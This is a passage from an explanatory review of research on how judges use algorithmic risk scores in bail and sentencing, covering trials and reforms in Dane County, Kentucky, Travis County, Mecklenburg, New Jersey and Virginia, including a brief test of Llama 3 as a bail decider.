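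The results for violent crime are an extreme example of this. Suppose that 5 percent of all defendants would have committed a violent crime if released on a signature bond, about the rate in the trial. Even with perfect foresight, someone who sets cash bail for 36 percent of defendants would then have false positives in at least 31 percent of cases, and someone who sets it for 25 percent would have them in at least 20 percent. A rule of never setting cash bail would be wrong in only 5 percent of cases, less often than either the judge or the PSA.

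The PSA was also at a disadvantage because its recommendation wasn't designed for this test. Dane County's formula combined the scores for missed court dates, new crimes and new violence into one recommendation. If it recommended cash bail because a man seemed likely to miss court, and he missed court without hurting anyone, the recommendation counted as a false positive for violence even though it was right about the missed court date. The judge's decisions could be false positives for the same reason, but less often, because the judge set cash bail less often than the formula recommended it.

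So the trial's comparison mainly tests the county's formula for turning scores into recommendations. It doesn't contradict the New York simulations, in which Kleinberg and colleagues set their algorithm to release as many people as the judges did. The PSA's scores might rank Dane County's defendants by risk better than the judge does, and the recommendations could still do worse than the judge because the county chose the wrong cutoffs. Researchers could use the same data to compare the judge with a more lenient formula based on the same scores.

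### How bad each mistake would have to be

Someone who badly wants to prevent crime may accept more false positives, so Ben-Michael and colleagues repeated the comparison for values of ℓ from 0.01 to 100. This range covers nearly any opinion about how harmful unnecessary cash bail is.

For missed court dates, the judge alone was clearly better than the PSA alone when ℓ was at least 1.63, and for new violent crimes, when ℓ was at least 0.35. Below those values, the data did not show which was better.

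The first of these thresholds seems easy to meet. Many people would consider unnecessary cash bail at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, because cash bail can lead to weeks in jail while a missed date may mean only a delay. The second threshold is harder to meet. A value of 0.35 means that failing to prevent a violent crime is a little less than three times as bad as imposing cash bail unnecessarily, and plenty of people would say that it is 10 times as bad. They can't learn from the trial whether to prefer the judge. The same is true of the judge in the earlier example, whose ℓ is only 0.25 because she considered a mistaken release four times as bad as a mistaken detention.

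The results were even less certain for white defendants and for women, for whom the data didn't show whether the judge or the PSA was better at dealing with missed court dates or new crimes. The PSA may also be useful in a few cases without this showing up in the overall averages. A rule estimated from the trial would show judges the PSA mainly for defendants with many risk factors.

### A language model as the judge

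The method works for any rule that researchers can apply to the recorded facts, so Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an openly available language model from 2024. They gave it the facts that the PSA uses and prompted it to choose between cash bail and release by weighing the risk of unnecessary incarceration against the risks of missed court dates, new crimes and new violence.

Llama 3 was harsher than the judge and had substantially more false positives for every outcome and in every group of defendants examined. Its total error rate was also higher, and its false negative rate was generally not significantly different from the judge's.

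The model's poor performance isn't very surprising. It was asked whether the risks were "too high" but wasn't given a cutoff, local data on how often defendants miss court or commit crimes, or the judge's other information about the case. The test shows that one 2024 model did badly with one prompt, but it is weak evidence about newer models or models trained on court outcomes.

### Whether the trial itself changed the judge's response

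Showing a judge the PSA in half of her cases may not have half the effect of showing it in all of them. Raji and Liu (2025) criticize the Dane County trial on these grounds in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. In their basic model, the judge has a decision in mind, and if the recommendation differs from it, she follows the recommendation with some probability. The usual analysis treats each case separately, but Raji and Liu argue that this probability may depend on what she has seen in earlier cases.

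A judge who values consistency and sees the PSA in only half of her cases may decide that ignoring it is fairest, because defendants with odd and even case numbers then get the same treatment. In one version of the model, she follows recommendations only if she receives them in more than a certain share of her cases. If that share is 60 percent, a trial that shows her the PSA in half of her cases will find almost no effect, even though she would always follow it if the court adopted it fully.

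Under Raji and Liu's other two models, a trial could be misleading in the opposite direction. In one, a judge starts to disregard warnings when there are too many. The Dane County judge received a recommendation for cash bail in about 18 percent of all cases, including those in which the PSA was hidden, and would have received one in about 36 percent under full adoption. In the other model, the judge loses trust in the tool as she notices its mistakes, and she would notice more of them if she saw it in every case.

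These possibilities come largely from psychology and from research on other work, such as doctors' tendency to tune out frequent alerts. Raji and Liu don't establish which, if any, describes the judge in Dane County. The last model also doesn't fit bail well, because a judge who follows a recommendation of cash bail seldom learns whether it was a mistake.

A judge might also learn from the PSA and apply the lesson in cases where the score is hidden. After seeing many scores, for instance, she might give more weight to recent missed court dates in all her cases. That would make the two halves of the trial more alike and mask some of the tool's benefit. Goldkamp and Gottfredson had randomized judges to avoid this problem.

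Raji and Liu describe randomizing at two levels as one remedy. Judges might be randomly assigned to see the tool in a quarter, half or all of their cases, with those cases also chosen at random. Researchers could then learn whether judges respond differently when they see the tool more often. Philadelphia's trial was a crude version of this, since judges saw the guidelines either always or never.

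This may explain why recommendations had more influence in Philadelphia, but the two trials differed in many other ways. Philadelphia's judges could also have been more likely to comply because they had helped to design the grid, because they were asked on the form to give a reason when they departed from it, or because the grid usually gave a range of amounts instead of a single answer.

Both trials also leave open how other judges would respond. Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of their method, based on interim data from about 40 percent of the trial's enrolled cases. Only one judge took part in that trial, by Raji and Liu's account. Randomizing cases makes the comparison between that judge's aided and unaided decisions more trustworthy, but the judge may not be typical. In Philadelphia, the seven guidelines judges in the main analysis used the same grid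 in the same court, and the share of decisions that agreed with it ranged from 64 to 91 percent across judges.

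## What changed when bail courts adopted risk tools

The trials in Philadelphia and Dane County involved only 17 judges in total. When a whole county or state adopts a risk tool, researchers can study every judge there and many thousands of defendants, but without random assignment. They also have to account for the other reforms that officials usually introduce with a tool, often to reduce the number of people in jail.

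Kentucky has the most useful evidence because most judges there were already using a risk score when the legislature began advising them on what to do with it. Researchers can therefore study the effect of the advice separately from the effect of the score.

### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky's incarcerated population grew quickly between 2000 and 2010. The legislature responded with House Bill 463, which took effect on June 8, 2011. Albright describes how bail worked before and after the law.

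Judges set initial bail over the phone. A pretrial officer first interviewed the defendant and filled in the state's own risk tool, a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Most questions were about criminal history, and a few were about the current charge and whether the defendant had a verified local address and a means of support. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail, the officer called a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offense, and gave the risk level but not the points. The judge decided within a few minutes.

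Before the law took effect, the officer and judge could ignore the risk level. Afterward they had to discuss it, and the law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk."

The recommendation to release defendants without money bail applied to about 90 percent of cases, but judges had been releasing only 32 percent of defendants that way. Albright calculates that a cutoff matching the judges' existing practice would have recommended release only for scores below 4, rather than below 14.

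### A small rise in releases

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the first study of the law's effects, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson used records of more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. Her event study looked for a break in the trends when the law took effect. Judges clearly changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released from jail rose only slightly. Missed court dates and new crimes before trial also increased. The changes in bail and release then faded as judges returned to their old habits.

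If judges had followed every recommendation, the law would have raised the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). The actual rise was much smaller, in large part because judges overrode recommendations, but also because some of the defendants spared money bail would have paid it and been released anyway.

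A court that releases more people gives more of them the chance to miss a hearing or commit a crime, so the increase in misconduct doesn't show that judges became worse at choosing whom to release. But the results fall far short of the improvements Kleinberg and colleagues simulated.

The law also changed which defendants came before judges by requiring police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. If that kept some of the least risky people out of jail, the remaining defendants would have been riskier on average, and misconduct could have risen even if judges had decided cases as before. Any comparison of Kentucky before and after June 2011 has to account for this possible change in defendants.

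### Separating the prediction from the recommendation

Suppose a judge who used to be told only that a defendant was at moderate risk is now also told that the law therefore recommends release. The prediction is the same, so if tools affect judges only by informing them, the recommendation should make no difference. If the recommendation also makes the consequences of a mistaken release less severe for the judge, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, she should release more people.

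Albright tested this with about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the risk calculation stayed the same. She left out offenses for which police were legally required to stop making arrests, so that the mix of defendants would be comparable.

Her first estimate is a difference-in-differences that uses high-risk defendants as the comparison group, because the law made no recommendation about them. Before the law, 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants avoided money bail. The law increased that share by 15 percentage points, or about half, while the rate for high-risk defendants hardly changed.

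This 15-point estimate probably overstates the effect of the recommendation alone. Some judges may not have asked about risk levels until the law required it, so the estimate could include the effect of hearing the prediction for the first time. To separate the two effects, Albright compared defendants just above and just below the cutoffs between risk levels.

| Cutoff | What changes at the cutoff | Jump before the law | Jump after the law |
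|---|---|---|---|
| Between 13 and 14 points | Label (moderate or high) and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Between 5 and 6 points | Label only (low or moderate) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

The jumps are differences in the percentage of defendants who avoided money bail. At the upper cutoff, the jump grew by 6.2 percentage points when the recommendation was introduced. Defendants just above that cutoff were also more likely to have a felony conviction, but equally so before and after the law, so subtracting one jump from the other cancels this difference out.

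The recommendation was the same on both sides of the lower cutoff, so only the label could have caused the jump there. That jump was about 80 percent as large before the law as after it, and Albright infers that judges had considered risk levels in about 80 percent of cases before the law required them to.

She then used that figure to adjust the 6.2 percentage points. If the label caused the whole 6.5-point jump at the upper cutoff before the law, but judges heard it in only 80 percent of cases, its full effect would be 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1 points. Making the label mandatory in the other 20 percent of cases would then account for about 1.6 of the 6.2 points, and the recommendation would account for at least 4.6. Among defendants with a risk score of 14, 16 percent avoided money bail, so an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points is a relative increase of roughly 30 to 40 percent.

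The lower end of that range depends heavily on the 80 percent figure, which comes from less than three months of data from before the law. If judges had considered the levels in only 60 percent of cases, the same calculation would give a minimum effect of about 2 points.

A simpler check by Albright, limited to people arrested for misdemeanors who had zero points, makes the result more believable. A judge can see without a tool that someone with a minor charge and no record is low-risk, so the label should have added almost no information. Yet the law raised the share of these defendants who avoided money bail by about 15 percentage points, from about 66 percent.

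This is strong evidence that recommendations influence judges independently of predictions. Albright cites similar evidence from immigration detention. David Hausman found that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement released half as many people after its tool stopped recommending release, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

It is less clear why recommendations have this effect. Albright argues that they protect judges from blame, since a judge whose decision turns out badly can point out that she followed the legislature's advice. She cites reports of New York City judges who told people in court that they were ordering releases only because the law forced them to. But Kentucky's judges may have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. They may also have learned something about the risk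 from the recommendation. The label "moderate risk" doesn't give a probability, so a judge who learned that the state considered such people safe to release might have concluded that the risk was lower than she had thought. That explanation is less plausible for people with no record and a minor charge.

### Where Kentucky's judges resisted

In cases the recommendation covered, the share of defendants who avoided money bail rose 15 percentage points from 31 percent, so judges still departed from the recommendation more than half the time. Their response varied with the risk score. Among defendants with a score of 0, 60 percent had already avoided money bail and the law added 14.8 percentage points, so judges dropped money bail for about 37 of every 100 who would otherwise have faced it. Among those with a score of 13, the law added 10.1 percentage points to a base of 18 percent, so judges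 dropped money bail for only about 12 of every 100 who would otherwise have faced it.

Judges therefore resisted the recommendation most for the riskiest people. Albright's study doesn't measure misconduct, so it can't show whether judges were skeptical where the tool could help most. They may have been, because the recommendation differed most from their usual practice in these cases. But if release is more likely to be a mistake for someone with 13 points than for someone with none, judges followed the recommendation most readily where it was most likely to be right, and the covariance in the gain formula would be positive.

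It also can't show that decisions became more accurate, and the Dane County trial did not find that they did. The recommendation increased leniency by 10 to 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13, which looks more like a general move toward release than judges getting better at telling defendants apart.

### Black and white defendants with the same label

Judges can create a racial gap by overriding the tool more often for one group, even when defendants receive the same label. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* describes a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to reject a release recommendation for a moderate-risk defendant if he was Black. Stevenson told the magazine that judges had treated "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. The magazine credits the study to her, but the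 finding appears to come from Albright's earlier paper on the same law, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019).

Suppose judges had released 20 percent of moderate-risk defendants of each race without money bail, and the recommendation raised the rate to 35 percent for white defendants and 28 percent for Black defendants. Both groups would be better off, but a gap of 7 percentage points would have opened between them.

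However, defendants with the same label don't always pose the same risk. Kentucky's moderate range ran from 6 to 13 points, so a fair comparison has to match defendants on more than the label. Stevenson's 2018 study found that the tool had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for differing trends across the state. This finding is compatible with a racial gap in who has to pay bail, because the gap in who stays in jail can be a different size.

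### Release without asking a judge

Kentucky also had a program that automatically released people without bail if they were arrested for low-level offenses. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimates that the program cut the total time arrestees spent in detention by 43 percent. The rate of missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. The rearrest rate rose by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance.

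The program increased releases much more than the 2011 law, which had raised them only modestly. The comparison is rough because the program covered only low-level arrests, where release is least controversial. Still, it suggests that judges' discretion was one limit on the law's effect. The program also led to more missed court dates, so removing the judge didn't produce the improvement without tradeoffs that appears in simulations.

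### Travis County, Texas

Judges in Travis County, which includes Austin, had no research-based risk score until January 14, 2013, apart from a short pilot. From that day, pretrial officers scored more than three-quarters of the people booked into jail. They used a tool from Ohio, with scores based on age at arrest, missed court dates, past jail terms, employment, housing stability and drug abuse. The officers often made a recommendation based on the score and passed it to the judge if they favored release.

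The county didn't publicize the exact date, so people arrested on January 13 should have been much like people arrested on January 14. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, therefore used a regression discontinuity with the date as the cutoff. Release without a financial bond rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent. Violent crime before trial did not increase, but there were some signs that nonviolent crime did.

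Neither the rise in release without a financial bond nor the fall in detention lasted more than two months.

In an earlier version of the study (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers 2018), the estimated effects on bond and detention were two to three times larger for poor defendants than for others. This would be expected if the main change was that fewer people had to pay for their release, but the difference could be due to chance. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers also repeated the analysis with 910 false start dates from before the policy. Only about 2 percent of those dates produced an apparent effect on bonds as large as the one estimated for the actual start date, and about 4 percent did so for detention.

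This is good evidence that something changed in January 2013, but it doesn't show that the score caused the change. The county introduced the score and the officers' recommendations together, and trained judges and staff around the same time. Sloan and colleagues suggest that the effect may have been short-lived because it came from enthusiasm after the training, or because judges stopped paying attention once the novelty wore off.

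The effect faded, which is a reason to doubt that better information caused most of it. A score contains as much information in April as in January, so judges who had found it useful should have kept using it. The officers may have lost interest too, in which case fewer recommendations would have reached the judges. The study's evidence is also weaker on when the effect ended than on whether it began, because defendants booked months apart are less comparable than those booked days apart.

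### Mecklenburg County, North Carolina

Mecklenburg County, which includes Charlotte, adopted the PSA in June 2014. In *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019) studied 93,950 cases there for the research organization MDRC. They used an interrupted time series, projecting the trend from before the change and comparing it with what happened afterward. They focused on arrests in December 2014, six months after the change.

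| Outcome | Projected from earlier trend | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Money bail in the final release decision | 51.1% | 40.4% |
| Detained after the magistrate hearing | 72.8% | 57.3% |
| Money bail at first appearance, domestic violence cases | 54.0% | 51.2% |
| Missed a court date | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| New charge before the case ended | 25.3% | 27.7% |
| New violent felony charge before the case ended | 2.4% | 2.9% |

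Mecklenburg had trained its court staff in risk-based decisions and encouraged them to release people without money bail, and these changes are a more likely explanation for the fall in money bail than the PSA. Most of the fall happened at the hearing where a magistrate sets the first release conditions after an arrest, and the magistrate does not see a PSA report. Staff prepare the report only for defendants who are still in jail after that hearing, and a judge sees it at their first appearance, usually on the next business day.

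Redcross and colleagues wanted to know whether the report had influenced the judges as well. They couldn't compare all first appearances, because magistrates were now releasing many people who would once have reached that stage. In domestic violence cases, however, state law kept magistrates from setting bail, so the same kinds of defendants still came before a judge. The use of money bail in these cases was only 2.8 points below the projection.

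That comparison has two weaknesses. Mecklenburg had used another risk tool since 2011, so its judges were switching from one score to another. The county's framework also made recommendations stricter for domestic violence charges, so a judge following it would have had less reason to become lenient in these cases than in others. The small change is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a court that had never used a tool.

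In a supplementary report, Redcross and colleagues found that release conditions in Mecklenburg matched the recommendation in 61 percent of cases, and that most departures were more lenient. The 61 percent is weak evidence of the tool's influence, since judges in Philadelphia often agreed with guidelines they had never seen. Mecklenburg judges could have departed in either direction, whereas Kentucky's recommendations were always lenient, so any override there had to be harsher. Judges therefore don't seem to distrust lenient advice in general. In both places, they may have been adjusting the recommendations toward their usual practice.

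Detention fell mostly among people who would have spent a day or two in jail, and the number held for more than 10 days hardly changed. About 29 percent of cases ended in a conviction, compared with a projected 33 percent. Redcross and colleagues suggest that convictions fell because fewer people were pleading guilty just to get out of jail. If they are right, the reforms had an important effect that measures of misconduct don't capture.

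It is hard to tell whether crime increased. According to the first report, the reforms had no detectable effect on new charges, but according to the supplement, the rates were slightly higher than expected. The earlier trend was so uneven that Redcross and colleagues didn't report statistical significance, and a larger share of defendants faced felony charges after the reforms. The foundation behind the PSA, now called Arnold Ventures, also paid for the evaluation. The evaluation is still worth considering, especially since its main finding is that the PSA report deserves little credit.

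### New Jersey's statewide reform

New Jersey made a bigger change on January 1, 2017, when it moved from a system that relied heavily on money bail to one based on risk. Law360's *NJ Bail Reform Sees Strides Despite Growing Pains* reports that the number of people who spent 10 or more days in jail fell by a third. The effect was more substantial than in Mecklenburg, where the reduction was mainly in short stays.

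Again, the results can't be credited to the PSA alone. Anderson, Redcross and colleagues (2019), who evaluated the reform for MDRC, describe it as a sweeping set of changes to the pretrial system. For example, people arrested on a warrant could no longer post bail before their first court appearance, and police arrested fewer of the people they charged. A state that gave its judges the PSA but kept its old bail rules shouldn't expect the same results.

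### More lenient or more accurate

These studies measure what happened to real defendants, including whether they were released, returned to court or pleaded guilty. They seldom show whether judges got better at choosing whom to release, because a court can also release more people by becoming more lenient.

To tell whether a tool improved judges' decisions or only made them more lenient, a researcher needs to know how much misconduct the same increase in releases would have caused without the tool. In New York, the most lenient judges released 6.6 more of every 100 defendants than the next most lenient group and had about 11 percent more missed court dates. Suppose a similar court adopted a tool and also released 6.6 more of every 100. If its missed court dates rose by 11 percent, the tool would have made the judges more lenient but no better at judging risk. If they rose by only 4 percent,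 the judges would probably have chosen better whom to release. Stevenson found that both releases and misconduct increased in Kentucky, but that isn't enough to determine which of these happened, and neither are the overall results from Travis County or Mecklenburg.

Even a favorable result of this kind would describe only the court as a whole. A net increase of 10 releases might mean that judges released 10 people they would once have detained, or that they released 40 such people and detained 30 they would once have released. Court records rarely contain enough detail to evaluate individual decisions. Kentucky's data include the defendant's risk level and the bail the judge set, but not what the officer told the judge on the phone. A judge who cited "flight risk" in rejecting a recommendation may have heard that the defendant was planning to leave the state, or may just have repeated a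 phrase that satisfied the law.

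## What changed when sentencing courts and parole boards adopted risk tools

A sentencing judge has to consider blame as well as risk, so she has more reasons than a bail judge to set a score aside. The best evidence on this comes from Virginia. According to *Judging Risk*, an article on how judges there use risk scores, Virginia was the first state to build a risk tool into its sentencing guidelines to keep low-risk drug and property offenders out of prison.

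*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) evaluated that tool and a second one for sex offenders. Judges clearly responded to both, but the study found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration among the nonviolent offenders the state had wanted to spare.

### Virginia's two tools

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required prisoners to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences, and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, the state aimed to divert 25 percent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and a new sentencing commission had to build a risk tool to choose which ones.

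The commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders and designed the tool to predict a new felony conviction within three years of return to the community. After a pilot, it launched the tool statewide on July 1, 2002. The tool covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses who have no violent convictions and for whom the guidelines recommend jail or prison. It assigns points for factors including age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. Being under 30 adds 13 points, more than the nine added for having been locked up five or more times as an adult.

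A prosecutor or probation officer fills in the worksheets. If the defendant scores below a cutoff, the judge sees a checked box on the cover sheet labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative is probation or, for someone facing more than a year in prison, possibly a shorter jail term. The commission chose the cutoff so that about a quarter of defendants would fall below it. The actual score is in the later pages, which don't give a probability of reoffending.

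The sex offender tool, launched a year earlier, can only make the sentencing recommendation more severe. A score above one of its three cutoffs raises the top of the guidelines range by 50, 100 or 300 percent. If the range was five to ten years, the top would become 15, 20 or 40 years.

Judges can ignore both tools, but they have to explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. They also share the decision with prosecutors. Most felony convictions come from guilty pleas, and the prosecution and defense have often agreed on a sentence they expect the judge to accept. The sentencing decisions Stevenson and Doleac describe therefore partly reflect these bargains.

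### Judges used the score, but incarceration did not fall

Defendants just below the nonviolent cutoff closely resembled those just above it in age, race, criminal record and recommended sentence. But Stevenson and Doleac report in their 2019 working paper that those just below it were about 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison and received sentences about 23 percent shorter. The 23 percent figure comes from a method that limits the influence of very long sentences. In the online appendix (2023) to the published article, the difference is 1.75 months, on an average of 10.7 months.

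The tool also seems to have influenced sentences for defendants whose scores were far from the cutoff. Sentences rose by about 10 percent for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7 percent for the fifth with the lowest. Judges still diverted only 44 percent of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect with a difference-in-differences analysis of the two years before and the two years after the tool's adoption, using ineligible people convicted of felonies as the comparison group. The appendix gives the results.

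| Outcome for eligible defendants | Estimated effect of the tool | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to jail or prison | +1.0 points | ±1.7 points |
| Length of sentence | +4% | ±4.5% |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | +0.8 points | ±1.1 points |

The state had intended the tool to reduce incarceration, but incarceration could stay the same because judges also reacted when the box was empty. An empty box could look like a recommendation against leniency. Suppose 25 of every 100 eligible defendants have a checked box and judges divert three more of them than before. If judges also divert three fewer of the other 75, the total number diverted doesn't change.

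If a court locks up the same number of people but chooses riskier ones, reoffending should fall, but it didn't in Virginia. Taken at face value, the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.3 percentage points in new felony convictions. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a reduction of about a quarter in missed court dates in New York. The same proportional reduction in new felony convictions in Virginia would be 3 or 4 percentage points, since 12 to 16 percent of nonviolent offenders there had one within three years.

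This is much stronger evidence against a large benefit than the small Dane County trial could provide. It rests on the assumption that eligible and ineligible defendants would have followed similar trends without the tool. About 30 percent of the defendants who appeared eligible never received a score, so the effect on those who did could be somewhat larger than the estimates.

The tool's influence then faded. The gap in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years and mostly indistinguishable from zero afterward. Judges diverted 45 to 50 percent of recommended defendants in the early years and 35 to 40 percent in the later years. Training may have reminded judges to use the tool at first, as it may have done in Travis County, or judges may have tried it and decided that it didn't help. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of judges said they always or almost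 always considered it. The later drop in use can't explain the disappointing results, though, because the main estimates cover the years when judges used the tool most.

### A weak predictor

One likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the tool didn't predict very well. Its AUC was 0.579, so it ranked about 42 percent of pairs in the wrong order. Stevenson and Doleac tried a modern learning algorithm that used far more information, including exact age and race, but its AUC was only 0.591. They suggest that the people in this group are too similar for any tool to separate them well. It is easier to distinguish a 70-year-old leaving prison after 40 years from a teenager convicted of a drug offense than to distinguish two people convicted of theft.

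The score still predicted reconviction to some extent. Among people who avoided incarceration, the reconviction rate was about 14 percentage points higher in the highest-scoring tenth than in the lowest-scoring tenth. Suppose judges had used the tool well, diverting five more of every 100 defendants, all from the safest tenth, and locking up five more from the riskiest tenth. Even if incarceration prevented those five from committing any new crimes for three years, the number of people with new convictions would fall by only 5 × 0.14, or 0.7 per 100. That is slightly more than the margin of error allows, but far less than the New York simulations might have led legislators to expect.

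Stevenson and Doleac also considered whether prison had made high-risk people more likely to offend after release, which could have offset the crimes it prevented while they were inside. They found no sign of this at the cutoff. People just above it, who received harsher sentences, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 points less likely within seven years. These effects seem too large, given that the chance of incarceration rose by only 6 points. Longer sentences for people who would have been locked up anyway could explain part of the difference, but chance was probably also a factor. New felony convictions did not differ significantly.

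### Why judges discounted youth

Another explanation, which Stevenson and Doleac emphasize, is that judges didn't want to follow the scores when sentencing young people. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of crime. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin discuss the conflict this creates in sentencing, where youth raises the estimate of risk but traditionally lessens blame. Teenagers and young adults are more impulsive and more easily led by friends, and many will stop offending as they grow up.

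Virginia's judges were more lenient toward defendants under 23 than toward older defendants with the same risk score and recommended sentence. The younger defendants were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid incarceration. The gap appeared both below the cutoff, where judges diverted 44 percent of people overall, and above it, where they diverted 16 percent. In the published appendix, younger defendants' sentences were about 23 percent shorter than those of older defendants with the same score, recommendation and judge.

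This leniency limits how much the tool can reduce crime. A judge who refuses to lock up a 21-year-old for risk that comes mostly from his age is setting aside some of the most useful information in the score. In the gain formula, c is low in cases where b, which counts only reoffending, may be high.

The tool nevertheless made sentencing harsher for young defendants. After its adoption, their chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences lengthened by about 12 percent. In their 2019 paper, Stevenson and Doleac estimated by simulation that the relative rise in incarceration would have been 15 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. The published appendix shows that this figure depends on how "following the recommendations" is defined.

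| Sentences below the cutoff | Sentences above the cutoff | Incarceration overall | Under 23, relative to older | Black, relative to white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What judges did | What judges did | +1.0 | +4 to +5 | −3 to 0 |
| No incarceration | What judges did | −19.3 | +12.1 | +3.4 |
| No incarceration, or 12 months in jail if the guidelines recommended prison | What judges did | −7.3 | +7.6 | −0.2 |
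| No incarceration, or 12 months in jail if the guidelines recommended prison | Average for people with the same score and guidelines | +4.7 | +11.4 | −2.3 |
| No incarceration | Average for people with the same score and guidelines | −7.3 | +15.8 | +1.2 |

All figures are in percentage points. The overall figures in the last two rows are probably too high, because an average sentence is almost never zero, so nearly everyone above the cutoff goes to jail or prison in the simulation.

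Incarceration can rise for the young relative to the old without more young people going to jail. The second row of results shows a policy under which every defendant recommended for diversion avoids incarceration and judges decide the other cases as they actually did. Nobody would receive a longer sentence under that policy, and young people would be better off than they actually were. The gap between young and old would widen by 12.1 points only because older people score below the cutoff more often and therefore benefit more.

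Judges kept the age gap small both by refusing to divert people classified as low-risk, who were disproportionately older, and by being lenient toward young people with high scores. The table helps to separate the two. Automatic diversion would raise the relative effect on the young from about 4 points to 12.1, and also ending judges' discretion above the cutoff would raise it to 15.8. The refusals to divert therefore account for about two-thirds of the difference, and the leniency for about a third. With the less generous version of diversion, each accounts for about half.

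Judges locked up many older, low-risk people, which sympathy for the young can't explain. The judges may have doubted the scores, thought the crimes deserved jail, or had nowhere else to send the defendants. Stevenson and Doleac cite research suggesting that judges divert more low-risk people in counties that offer alternatives such as mental health treatment.

### Skepticism, a different aim or an error

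A judge might give a 21-year-old a shorter sentence than a 40-year-old with the same score for several reasons. Since the younger man got 13 of his points for his age, he probably has a shorter criminal record. The judge may think he is less to blame, which would be an omitted payoff. Or she may think his short record makes him safer than the tool predicts. She would then be doubting the prediction, and if the tool is right about age, she would be mistaken.

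Stevenson and Doleac favor the explanation based on blame, and some good evidence supports it. American law has long treated the young more gently, with separate juvenile courts and special provisions for offenders in their early twenties. Judges in Virginia were also more lenient toward women and unemployed people than toward others with the same scores, which looks more like mercy than disagreement about risk. And the leniency toward the young hardly changed when the researchers accounted for their own risk estimate, which used exact age. If judges had been correcting the tool's crude treatment of age, the measured leniency should have shrunk.

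We can't tell from this evidence what judges believed, because nobody asked them to predict whether these defendants would reoffend. A judge who underestimates how much youth raises the risk of reoffending would produce the same pattern as one who estimates it accurately but thinks young defendants deserve mercy. A judge could also both underestimate the risk and favor mercy.

A different error could lead judges to follow the score too closely. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"*, a summary of Stevenson and Slobogin's article, warns that judges who don't know what affects a score may make decisions that contradict their own reasoning. For example, a judge who thinks youth lessens blame may assume that a young man's high score reflects a bad record rather than his age, and give him a harsher sentence. Such misunderstandings may explain part of the 4-point relative rise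 in incarceration for the young. If so, a judge who learned how the tool treated age might follow it less often and come closer to the sentences she wanted to give.

The results for young defendants therefore support one part of the skepticism hypothesis, that judges can limit a score's influence where the score is highly informative. They give much less support to the idea that judges do so because they disbelieve the score. Stevenson and Doleac argue that the same leniency may have led researchers to overestimate judges' prediction errors in bail cases. The warning is reasonable, but leniency toward young defendants can't explain all of those errors. Rambachan and Ludwig's test allowed judges in New York to tolerate different levels of risk for defendants of different ages, and at least a fifth of the judges still failed.

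### Black and white defendants in Virginia

The nonviolent tool doesn't use race, but it uses facts associated with race. Among defendants with the same recommended sentence, White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to receive the low-risk label. Prior incarceration, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the gap in scores. Employment and marital status are especially controversial inputs because being unemployed or single isn't a crime.

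Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that adopting the tool widened the racial gap in sentencing statewide. One explanation is that judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly, so the scores added little to the gap. Among people with the same score, recommended sentence and judge, Black defendants' sentences were about 12 percent longer. As with the estimate for young people, this difference remained after the researchers accounted for their own measure of risk.

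The statewide average may hide differences between courts. In the 2019 paper, Stevenson and Doleac separately examined the half of judges whose sentences changed most at the cutoff. In their courts, sentences for Black defendants lengthened by about 17 percent relative to those for white defendants. Black defendants' higher scores explain part of this increase, but these judges were also more willing to be lenient despite a high score when the defendant was white. The researchers call the result a red flag but hesitate to generalize from it, because judges who respond strongly to a tool may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

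The simulations suggest that full compliance wouldn't reliably have helped or hurt Black defendants relative to white ones. The racial gap in incarceration grew most when everyone below the cutoff avoided incarceration, because white defendants are more often labeled low-risk and so benefited more from that policy. When low-risk people facing prison received a year in jail instead, the gap hardly changed. A state can therefore alter a tool's racial effects by changing how scores affect sentences, without changing the predictions.

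### A low score as protection for the judge

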